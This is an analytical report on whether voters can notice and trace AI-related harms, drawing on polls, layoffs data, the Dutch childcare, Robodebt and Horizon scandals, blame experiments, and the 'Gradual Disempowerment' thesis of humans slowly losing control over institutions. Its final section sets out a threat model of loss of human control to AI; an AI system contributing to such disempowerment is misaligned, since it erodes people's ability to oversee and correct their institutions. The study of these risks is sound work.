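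Other polls also show that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held this view around the end of May. Greater familiarity doesn't seem to reassure people. Gallup (2026) found that familiarity with AI and negative views of it had both increased in every age group, and that 47 percent of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier.

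So an instigator who wanted to warn voters about a loss of human control would not first have to explain why it matters. But much of this worry is about things that haven't happened yet. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate, but who still has his job. A voter can hold a fear like that for years without feeling any effect of AI, or while feeling effects unrelated to that fear.

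General worry could still influence votes, because people can judge politicians on their positions before a policy has had any effect. Ortutay and Sanders also quote a science teacher in Utah who complained that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they want. She didn't need to lose anything to connect a permissive decision with a particular politician. But most worried voters have no obvious candidate to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

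### Using AI without knowing it

In late 2024 Gallup and the nonprofit Telescope asked about 4,000 American adults about everyday products with AI features, such as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps and streaming services. Ninety-nine percent had used at least one in the past week. According to Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, 64 percent didn't realize that they were using AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* gives the same result as 36 percent who did realize it. (Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025) has the 64 percent the wrong way round.)

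This resembles Mettler's finding that nearly everyone who denied using a government social program had used one. Both surveys compare people's answers about a category with their answers about particular things in it, so both results depend on whether respondents accept the researchers' definition of the category. Gallup defined AI as computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and someone who doesn't think of a weather app that way isn't obviously wrong.

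The two surveys also differ in more important ways. Mettler's respondents had received money or services that a legislature chose to give them, so their answers had some bearing on whether they could credit a politician. Gallup's respondents were mostly ignorant of a technical fact about a product. A driver who doesn't know that a navigation app contains AI still knows that the app chose the route, and can ignore it. But Gallup's respondents had less reason to hide the truth, since a weather app carries none of the stigma of food stamps, and they only had to remember one week. Gallup's survey therefore probably measures ignorance more accurately than Mettler's, though the ignorance it measures matters less.

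Newer surveys mostly record what people say about their own AI use, without checking whether they are right. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows the share of Americans who say they never use AI for personal activities falling from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November. If Gallup's 99 percent still held, nearly all of that 38 percent were using products with AI in them. The fall means more people were knowingly using AI, probably chatbots in most cases, but it doesn't show whether they had become better at recognizing AI inside other products.

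Small changes in wording also make a large difference to survey answers. Brookings cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 28 percent of adults said they used AI tools at least once a week, and a Pew survey in which 57 percent said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. If the two questions meant the same thing, the Pew figure should be smaller, because several times a week is a stricter threshold. Presumably "interact with" made people think of recommendations and automated phone lines as well as tools they had chosen to open.

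### Knowing that software assessed you

Gallup could check people's answers because researchers know which products contain AI. When an employer, landlord, insurer or government agency uses software to make a decision about someone, usually only that organization and its supplier know what the software did. A survey asking job applicants whether AI had screened them would mostly collect guesses, unless the researchers could match the answers with employers' records. This makes it hard to say what share of applicants, tenants, patients or benefit claimants know that an algorithm assessed them. Most of the available evidence is about what they could know.

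Job applicants often have little evidence of whether AI or a person rejected them. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes employers using AI agents to score and reject résumés before a person reads them. The rejected applicant gets a standard email or no reply, as applicants did when people read the résumés. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday for discrimination, had an unusual clue. According to his complaint, he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. An employer could remove that clue by delaying rejection emails until the morning.

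Tenants in the United States are somewhat better placed, because federal law requires landlords to tell rejected applicants when a screening company's report contributed to the refusal. In 2021, a building's managers told Mary Louis, a tenant in Massachusetts, that a screening service had turned her down. The report gave her a score without explaining how the company had calculated it. She joined a lawsuit against the company, SafeRent, which settled in 2024 without admitting fault.

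Both of them found out enough to go to court, so we can't tell from their cases how many people never suspect anything. Connecticut legislators evidently thought the number was large enough to matter. Since October 2026, a state law has required companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring or other employment decisions. But an applicant who gets this notice still wouldn't know whether the AI had rejected them or had ranked them highly before a manager chose someone else.

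Applicants who get an interview have even less reason than rejected ones to ask how the employer chose.

### What happened when researchers told people about the AI

An experiment in Britain gives some idea of how people might react if they knew. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analyzed answers from 1,198 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel. Each person read three short descriptions of how a public service in their country might work, one each about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each description appeared in one of five versions, chosen at random, and stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Participants then answered questions about trust in government, whether people were losing control over important decisions, and whether the state should use more or less AI.

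The table gives the average sense of losing control for each version, where a higher number means a greater sense of loss.

| Version | What participants read | Sense of losing control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | People do most of the work, slowly and with some mistakes | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | AI makes the service faster and cheaper | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | The state also no longer has the skilled staff to do without AI | 5.43 |
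| Benefits and contestability | Officials also approve AI decisions unread, and few objections reach a person | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | Nobody can tell how the AI reaches its decisions either | 5.43 |

When the description mentioned only benefits, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people also felt somewhat less in control. All three descriptions that added a risk lowered trust below its level under human officials, and 66 to 71 percent of participants who read them wanted the state to use less AI.

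The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The added paragraphs were strongly worded. For example, the tax version about contestability ended by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". All three risks also had nearly the same effect, so participants may have reacted more to the negative tone than to any particular risk. In a pre-test of 301 people, each risk paragraph changed the specific belief it was meant to change, but Wuttke and colleagues compared each one only with the human version, not with the other risk paragraphs. They also had no version in which human officials were overworked, unaccountable and impossible to appeal against, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to bad administration.

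A bigger limitation for the question of visibility is that the researchers told everyone about the AI, so participants didn't have to notice anything themselves. In the hypothetical benefits agency, nobody tells claimants that the staff no longer check the software's recommendations. Their experience would be closer to the version with only benefits. Decisions would arrive faster, and claimants might come to trust the agency a little more. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency can hide later losses of control.

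### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some effects of AI seem much harder to miss. When a company announces layoffs and names AI as the reason, the workers know what happened to them and were given a reason. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the layoffs attributed to AI were well under 1 percent of the total over that period. They attract far more attention than that share would suggest because each announcement gives reporters a date, a company and a number of people.

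But the labels are unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the reasons companies give for job cuts, recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. The number jumped again in November, with consumer goods makers and insurers now among the companies citing AI. A few large announcements can change a monthly total a lot, but AI's real effect on employment can hardly have shrunk by 97 percent in five months while businesses were adopting more of it. Part of the swing must come from what companies choose to say.

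A company can overstate AI's part because "we are automating" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "our sales are falling". Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) notes that some companies are cutting jobs even so. AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the workers' jobs, if a company cuts staff to pay for data centers and software. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, has said that the money for those jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves. Calling these "AI layoffs" would mislead a voter who took it to mean that a machine now does the work, though the term isn't exactly false. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast: an employer citing AI should be able to name the work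 that AI changes.

Companies also have reasons to understate AI's role. Fortune (2024) reported that UPS's chief executive said new technology, including machine learning, had helped make the company's largest layoffs possible. A spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers.

In 2025 New York began asking employers who file mass-layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed. According to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices in nearly a year, covering almost 28,300 workers. None of the notices listed AI as the reason. Nationally, employers attributed nearly 5 percent of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2025 to AI. At that rate, about 1,300 of the New York workers would have lost their jobs to AI.

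The zero could be partly chance, since a handful of companies account for many of the cuts that employers attribute to AI. But the question covers automation of any kind, which makes zero hard to believe. Companies also gain nothing by ticking a box on a government form, whereas they tell investors about AI to impress them.

The largest omission from Goldman's 208,000 is jobs that disappear without a layoff, through hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In a survey of businesses in and around New York City, the New York Fed found very few firms that had laid people off because of AI, but some that had cut back on hiring. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers in general. Graduates who can't find a first job notice that, but they can't identify the vacancies that employers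 decided not to advertise.

As of June 2026, Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. Companies blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November, or about 13,000 a month. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that companies were right to blame AI. Their announced cuts include some that AI didn't cause, while the model estimates a net effect that includes hiring that never happened. The errors may just be similar in size.

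Voters can see layoffs, but layoffs often mislead them about whether AI is the cause or how large its effect is. Layoffs also mainly reflect AI's effect on work. A government agency could hand most of its decisions to AI without laying anyone off, by leaving posts empty as people retired.

### Officials who sign but no longer decide

In the experiment's tax version about contestability, a human auditor still has to sign every assessment, but there are so many that auditors approve most of them unread. The AI also does the first review of any objection. Participants disliked this arrangement as soon as they read about it, but a real taxpayer would still receive an assessment with an auditor's name on it.

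Something similar has happened with much simpler software. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out claims where the treatment didn't match a diagnosis on the company's list, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the account and said the program was a simple tool for paying doctors faster. Patients could see that the insurer had refused to pay, but they had no way to see how long a doctor had spent on their claim.

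After ten years, half the staff at the benefits agency handle twice the claims, so officials have a quarter of the time for each one. If they once had the 20 minutes a proper check takes, they now have five. Claimants don't see this happen. The forms and the official's title can stay the same, and so can most of the decisions if the software is good. But the agency has lost the ability to decide differently, which may not matter to anyone until the software starts making a new kind of mistake or the legislature wants the agency to change course.

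The agency could miss the change too. Suppose the staff overturned 8% of the software's recommendations in the first year and none in the tenth. The software may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading. Managers could find out by inserting recommendations they knew were wrong and counting how many the staff caught. Claimants can't run that test because each sees only one decision, and a wrong refusal looks the same whether the official misjudged the claim or never read it.

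## Whom do people blame when an automated system does harm?

In at least three countries, people harmed by an automated system have traced the harm to their government or to a company it owned. Only one of the three systems used machine learning. The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications to flag suspect childcare benefit claims, although much of the damage came from harsh rules that staff applied afterward. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic that would have been just as wrong if clerks had done it by hand. The British Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software with bugs.

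| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Harsh repayment rule from about 2009, learning model from 2013 | Pilot in April 2015, mass notices by late 2016 | 1999 |
| Early complaints | By 2010; letters to a minister from December 2013 | Widespread by December 2016 | Around 2000 |
| Who connected the cases | National Ombudsman (2017), journalists (2018), members of parliament | Volunteers and journalists (2016–17), legal aid lawyers (2019) | *Computer Weekly* and a postmasters' group (2009) |
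| Decisive court ruling | October 2019 | November 2019 | December 2019 |
| Admission of fault | Compensation for one group in late 2019, for others from March 2020 | Refunds in May 2020, apology in June 2020 | Settlement and apology in December 2019 |
| Cost to politicians | Cabinet resigned in January 2021; the prime minister's party came first again in March | Government lost the 2022 election, for many reasons | No minister resigned |

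The three rulings came within eight weeks of one another, apparently by coincidence. The Australian ruling came less than five years after the scheme began, while the British one took twenty years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid parents part of their childcare costs. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the payments went wrong. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, essentially because the authority would handle so many payments that it needed to run like a machine. From about 2009, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent had missed part of a required contribution or left out a signature. No law explicitly required this "all or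 nothing" rule. The state's own lawyer preferred judging each case on its merits but said the strict rule was legally arguable, and the courts let it stand.

In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had been using fake addresses to claim benefits other than childcare support, and politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax authority used its learning model to pick out applications for staff to check by hand. It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare agency was under suspicion, assuming without any supporting figures that 80 percent of them were in the wrong. The authority received €25 million for the extra checks and had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments.

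Victims wrote to Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare policy, in December 2013 and June 2014. But the finance ministry ran the payments, and each ministry could wait for the other. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the contribution a parent had missed. Asscher's officials opposed changing the rule, and the proposal lapsed. The National Ombudsman reported on 232 of the families in August 2017, but the government treated them as an isolated case. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began covering the story in September 2018, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, reversed its earlier rulings.

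By then the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) adds that social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019. Asscher, who by then led the opposition Labour Party, stepped down on January 14, 2021, a month after the inquiry reported. The whole cabinet resigned the next day. In the March election, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party, the VVD, came first again and rose from 33 seats to 34, according to The Loop's *The Liberal Party once again emerges as the largest party*. D66, another governing party, rose from 19 to 24. The same four parties formed the next cabinet.

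People had noticed the affair. In a survey around the time of the election, I&O Research (2021) found that it had damaged trust in government in 71 percent of cases, and that 47 percent of the people who had followed it thought the resignation wasn't enough. But *I&O-Zetelpeiling* (Driessen, Kanne and Griep, 2021), a seat projection from January, found that the resignation had hardly changed how people intended to vote, and that VVD voters cared little about the affair. Mariken van der Velden, a political communication scholar quoted in DW's *Dutch elections*, points out that those voters mostly don't depend on state benefits. Rutte was also popular for his handling of the pandemic. Cas Mudde, a political scientist interviewed in C-REX's *The covid-19 vote* (2021), blames the media and says the scandal played no role in the campaign.

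Voters who did want to punish someone had a difficult choice, because Labour had run the childcare ministry from 2012 to 2017 and much of parliament had called for the crackdown. In *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Rutte on the government's resignation*, Rutte (2021) said that "if the system as a whole fails, we are all responsible". That may have been true, but it gave voters no particular person to remove. They found it easier to reward Omtzigt, who received more than 340,000 personal votes in 2021. His new party won 20 seats in 2023, although by then he had also campaigned on many other issues.

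### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The tax office knew what a person had earned over a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the year's income by 26. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the second half. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Anyone who disagreed had to find payslips that could be years old.

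The legal magazine LSJ reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. Volunteers collected people's stories on a website called #NotMyDebt, and journalists reported them. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry, notes heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it until November 2019. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

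The Robodebt scheme could have ended much sooner. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. But those first-level decisions were not public, and the department didn't appeal them, though an appeal could have led to a published ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department cancelled her debt, which left the court nothing to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second client's case, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful.

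Australians re-elected the government in May 2019, two and a half years after the story broke. It lost in May 2022 to the Labor Party, which had promised a royal commission (an inquiry with power to compel evidence). Scott Morrison had taken the scheme to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. In July 2023 the commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation, a finding he rejected. Responsibility was traced more precisely than in the Dutch case, to a named politician and a particular decision, but only more than a year after he had lost office.

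Two by-elections in 2023 gave mixed evidence on whether voters blamed the ministers involved. In April, Labor won the seat of Alan Tudge, a former minister in charge of the scheme. In July, eight days after the commission's report, voters in the former seat of Stuart Robert, another minister who had defended the scheme, gave his party a larger majority than in 2022.

### Horizon

The British government owns the Post Office, but self-employed postmasters run most of its branches. From 1999, they kept their accounts on Horizon, accounting software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. *No ordinary scandal* (2025) reports that some Fujitsu employees knew in advance that Horizon could produce false losses or gains. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office made the postmaster pay it and often prosecuted them. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*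 reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015.

Postmasters complained from the start, but the Post Office often told them that nobody else had the problem. In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories together, and later that year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch over Horizon, helped found a campaign group. More than 500 postmasters eventually sued. In December 2019 the Post Office settled, and the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) began in September 2020 and could compel evidence from June 2021. Its chair concluded in July 2025 that senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

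The court had settled the main technical question by the end of 2019, but the political reaction peaked four years later, after a television drama about Bates aired in January 2024. The drama was the instigator for millions of people who would never read a court judgment. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

The scandal still did politicians very little harm. Ministers from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives had all overseen the Post Office, usually treating it as a business that ran itself. Ed Davey, a Liberal Democrat, had refused to meet Bates when he was the responsible minister in 2010, and was heavily criticised for this in early 2024. Six months later he led his party to 72 seats, its best result in a century. The Post Office, by contrast, had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people by late 2025, according to its *We apologise unreservedly*.

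### What made the tracing possible

In all three cases the victims were identifiable because each had received a demand for a particular sum. Such a demand is hard to overlook, and it gives the victim a document that a lawyer or journalist can compare with other people's. These comparisons mattered a great deal, because one postmaster with a shortfall looks like a thief or a poor bookkeeper, while seven with shortfalls on the same computer system suggest a fault in the system.

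A legal standard also helped, because judges only had to decide whether a particular debt was lawful or a particular piece of software reliable, not whether fighting benefit fraud was worthwhile. But legal standards can delay tracing. Dutch courts upheld the "all or nothing" rule for years, and the tax authority took their rulings as proof that it was acting properly.

The last factor was records that somebody could force the government to hand over. The Australian government gave the royal commission over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce that the commission relied heavily on emails and briefing papers. The Dutch inquiry found worse gaps. In 2015 senior tax officials noted that they should tell politicians about the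 innocent parents whom the group approach would harm. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found nothing to show what had become of it. Eric Wiebes, the minister at the time, could not remember hearing about it. He resigned from the cabinet in January 2021, although the inquiry could not establish whether officials had ever told him.

The learning model was among the last things investigators examined. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the model had used nationality in a discriminatory way between at least March 2016 and October 2018. By then the demands for repayment had brought down one minister. Parents hadn't needed to know about the model to know they had been wronged, and without the repayment demands, probably no one would have looked at it.

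### Do people excuse officials who follow an algorithm?

Legal scholars and ethicists have worried that officials could follow software's advice and then blame the software when things go wrong. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this with 2,765 Americans. Each participant read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

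Participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale. Overruling the algorithm raised blame by about 6 percent. The source of the advice made no significant difference, and none of this affected whether people would vote for the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, the differences were not statistically significant. The results suggest that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. People also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Some commented that judges "hold the office" and should use their own judgment.

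Officials may still expect software to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, who found that a lenient recommendation made judges about 50 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation, though they may also have trusted the score. If Albright's explanation is right, officials could defer to software for protection that the public wouldn't give them.

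Experiments elsewhere disagree:

- In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people and found that they held public organizations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff.
- In China, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 people, who blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision.

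The Dutch participants had lived through a national scandal about this kind of discrimination, which could have made them less forgiving than people elsewhere. Chinese citizens can't vote their government out and may be careful about criticizing it in a survey, though that caution should apply to human errors as well. The two studies also described different kinds of failure. Given these differences, I wouldn't attribute the conflicting results to national culture or any other single cause.

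The Dutch experiment also found that people assigned more responsibility when the public body had built the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. *A cross cultural replication of citizens blame of politicians* (2025), a study of 3,600 participants that did not involve AI, similarly found that people blame politicians less for a failing service when a private company runs it. The original study in England had not found this effect. Hiring a supplier may therefore protect politicians from blame more than using an algorithm does. Of the three scandals, Horizon, the one with a private supplier at its center, took by far the longest to unravel, although postmasters also had to overcome criminal convictions.

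In all of these studies, as in the British experiment on AI in public services, participants were told who or what had made the decision. The questions were about a judge, a public body or the government in general. The results are little evidence of whether people would blame a legislator who had allowed the software years earlier.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish found that people tend to hold the nearest human operator responsible, even one who had little control over the system. The term "moral crumple zone" refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

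One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the designers had built a system that did the easy flying and handed back control when something went wrong. Blaming the crash on pilot error overlooks that design.

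The postmasters who used Horizon fit the idea even better. They could enter transactions, but they couldn't see how Horizon had calculated a balance or whether Fujitsu's staff had altered it remotely. Yet the Post Office held them liable for the shortfalls it showed. For years, each conviction also seemed to confirm that the software was sound.

Experiments offer some support for Elish's idea. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, human advisers averaged a score of 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. People who followed an AI therefore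 kept slightly more of the responsibility, but the difference was very small.

Companies can blame either the software or the people who review its decisions. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) warn that an institution can say "the algorithm made the decision" to draw attention away from the people who chose and deployed it. They also describe a 2023 lawsuit in which families accuse UnitedHealth, an American insurer, of using an inaccurate algorithm to deny care. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If that is true, the reviewers bear real responsibility. But if reviewers have almost no time to disagree with the software, as seems to have happened at Cigna, blaming them overlooks whoever set their workload.

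At the hypothetical benefits agency, an angry claimant would probably blame the official whose name is on the letter. The American experiment suggests that the public might be unwilling to excuse that official, but people might still never ask who let the agency cut its staff.

### The harms that nobody traced

The three scandals don't show how often tracing succeeds, because they are famous only because it did. Three known cases could be three out of four or three out of three hundred. They also distort the picture of which harms occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 automated systems do serious harm, half by demanding money from people and half by quietly paying people less than they are owed. If people trace 20 percent of the first kind and 1 percent of the second, there will be ten known cases of wrongful demands and, on average, half a case of underpayment. About 95 percent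 of the known scandals would involve demands for money, and an observer might conclude that automated harms usually come to light, even though people had traced only about one in ten.

AlgorithmWatch's *How and why algorithms discriminate* and Tech Policy Press' *How algorithmic systems automate inequality* both point out that the people affected seldom see what the software did in their case, so many harms probably stay hidden. Even people who know they have lost something may not pursue it. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that it counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing.

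The same caution applies to the features the three cases share. To show that letters, legal standards and records make tracing more likely, researchers would also need harms that had those features and stayed hidden. The early years of each scandal come close. Postmasters had written demands and a court system in 2005, as did Dutch parents in 2014, but neither group could yet get a government to admit that the problem was general. If the Post Office had replaced Horizon in 2008, before anyone published the seven stories together, most of the convictions up to then might still stand.

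Researchers could estimate how many harms go untraced by auditing a random sample of automated systems and counting how many of the harms they find were already public. No such count seems to exist for any country.

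## Could voters trace a gradual loss of human control to the decisions that allowed it?

The victims of the Dutch, Australian and British scandals all received a demand for money. A gradual loss of human control might never produce such a demand. People could keep getting their benefits, perhaps faster than before, while losing the ability to change how the agency that pays those benefits behaves.

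### Why a state might stop responding to its voters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control of whole societies without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed, because no economy, army or tax office has ever run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people.

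A government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to keep people educated and employed. It can't count on soldiers to obey an order they find monstrous, and the officials who apply its laws can bend a rule that makes no sense in a particular case. If AI did most of the work, the government could get its revenue from the profits of AI companies and use AI for much of its policing and paperwork. It would then lose much less by ignoring the public. Elections would continue, but the winners might rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

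Officials would have ordinary reasons to agree to each step. AI can be cheaper than clerks, it doesn't take bribes, and a country that refuses to use it may fall behind one that does. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people might be richer and safer, with less crime and better public services, but still have less and less say. In the harsher outcome, they would lose basic freedoms and might struggle to afford necessities.

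The closest existing case that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011, after studying countries over long periods, that relying more on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it had done so since the 1970s, when many governments took control of the revenue. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it may threaten weak democracies more than strong ones.

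Retired people are hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet their anger led Congress to repeal the 1988 Medicare act. Evidently a group can keep a lot of influence mainly by voting and organizing. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have savings and working relatives, and that most workers expect to retire one day. No country has had a whole population that did little paid work and didn't serve in the army.

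AI could also give elected politicians more control over the state. A governor who wants clerks to treat claimants differently has to persuade and retrain many people, while software can apply a new rule the next morning. Voters would gain from this only if politicians still knew what to ask for and could check whether they had got it.

### Which of these claims has anyone measured?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A goal that would be met anyway doesn't count, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise. Whoever is in control has to be able to change their goals, sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They also need enough capacity to handle obstacles, and the parts of their organization have to work toward roughly the same goals.

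On this definition, voting is one of the public's ways of intervening, but it is limited by how well the public can sense a loss of influence. Voters who don't realize that their influence has fallen have no reason to vote about it, even in a fair election.

The definition also separates delegation from loss of control. Chin and colleagues point out that a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. A legislature could let software decide every benefit claim and stay in control, as long as it could tell whether the software followed the law and could change the software if it didn't. Control can also be lost at only one level, as when the agency's managers can't explain individual refusals but the legislature still decides who is eligible.

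In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) explains why institutions might not protect this ability. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, invisible risks. Sahoo argues that each crisis pulls money and skilled people away from long-term work, until the institution can no longer do that work and has to rely on AI. The AI's goals then stay fixed while people's values change. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and some attention is reserved for important problems.

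Those figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, in a model that already contains a threshold below which recovery isn't feasible, so they are not forecasts. The simulation shows that the story is consistent, but someone who doubts that institutions work this way has no reason to accept the dates.

Researchers have measured some parts of this process. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 percent of the test problems, against 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. Another study found that doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding growths. So individuals can lose skills by relying on AI, sometimes quickly. To show how much the American economy still depends on people, Kulveit and colleagues report that labor has received around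 60 percent of national income for over a century. But nobody has measured whether states respond less to citizens as AI makes citizens less necessary, and that central claim rests on argument and historical analogy.

### Would people notice that they had less influence?

People who pay a new tax can compare this month's pay with last month's. They have no such figure for their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that researchers often lack an outside reference point too. Influence depends on what would have happened if the public had wanted something else, so when an agency does what people want, they can't tell whether it is responding to them or would have done the same anyway.

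Experts disagree about how much influence voters have today. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with opinion polls and concluded in 2014 that average Americans had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans wanted the same thing in about nine cases out of ten, so average citizens usually got what they wanted anyway. If researchers with two decades of polls can't settle the question, ordinary voters probably wouldn't notice their influence falling by a third.

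Better service would make the decline even harder to notice, a pattern Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". A claimant whose payment arrives in two days instead of six weeks has good reason to be pleased. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as the complexity of laws and AI's role in writing them. These could help researchers, but they mostly measure how much AI does rather than whether people can still overrule it.

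Even people who notice something wrong might not complain. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes citizens who respond to automated welfare decisions with resignation or scattered resistance, and suggests that their electronic representatives could also disengage on their behalf. A claimant whose AI assistant handled all the correspondence might never find out how hard it had become to reach a person.

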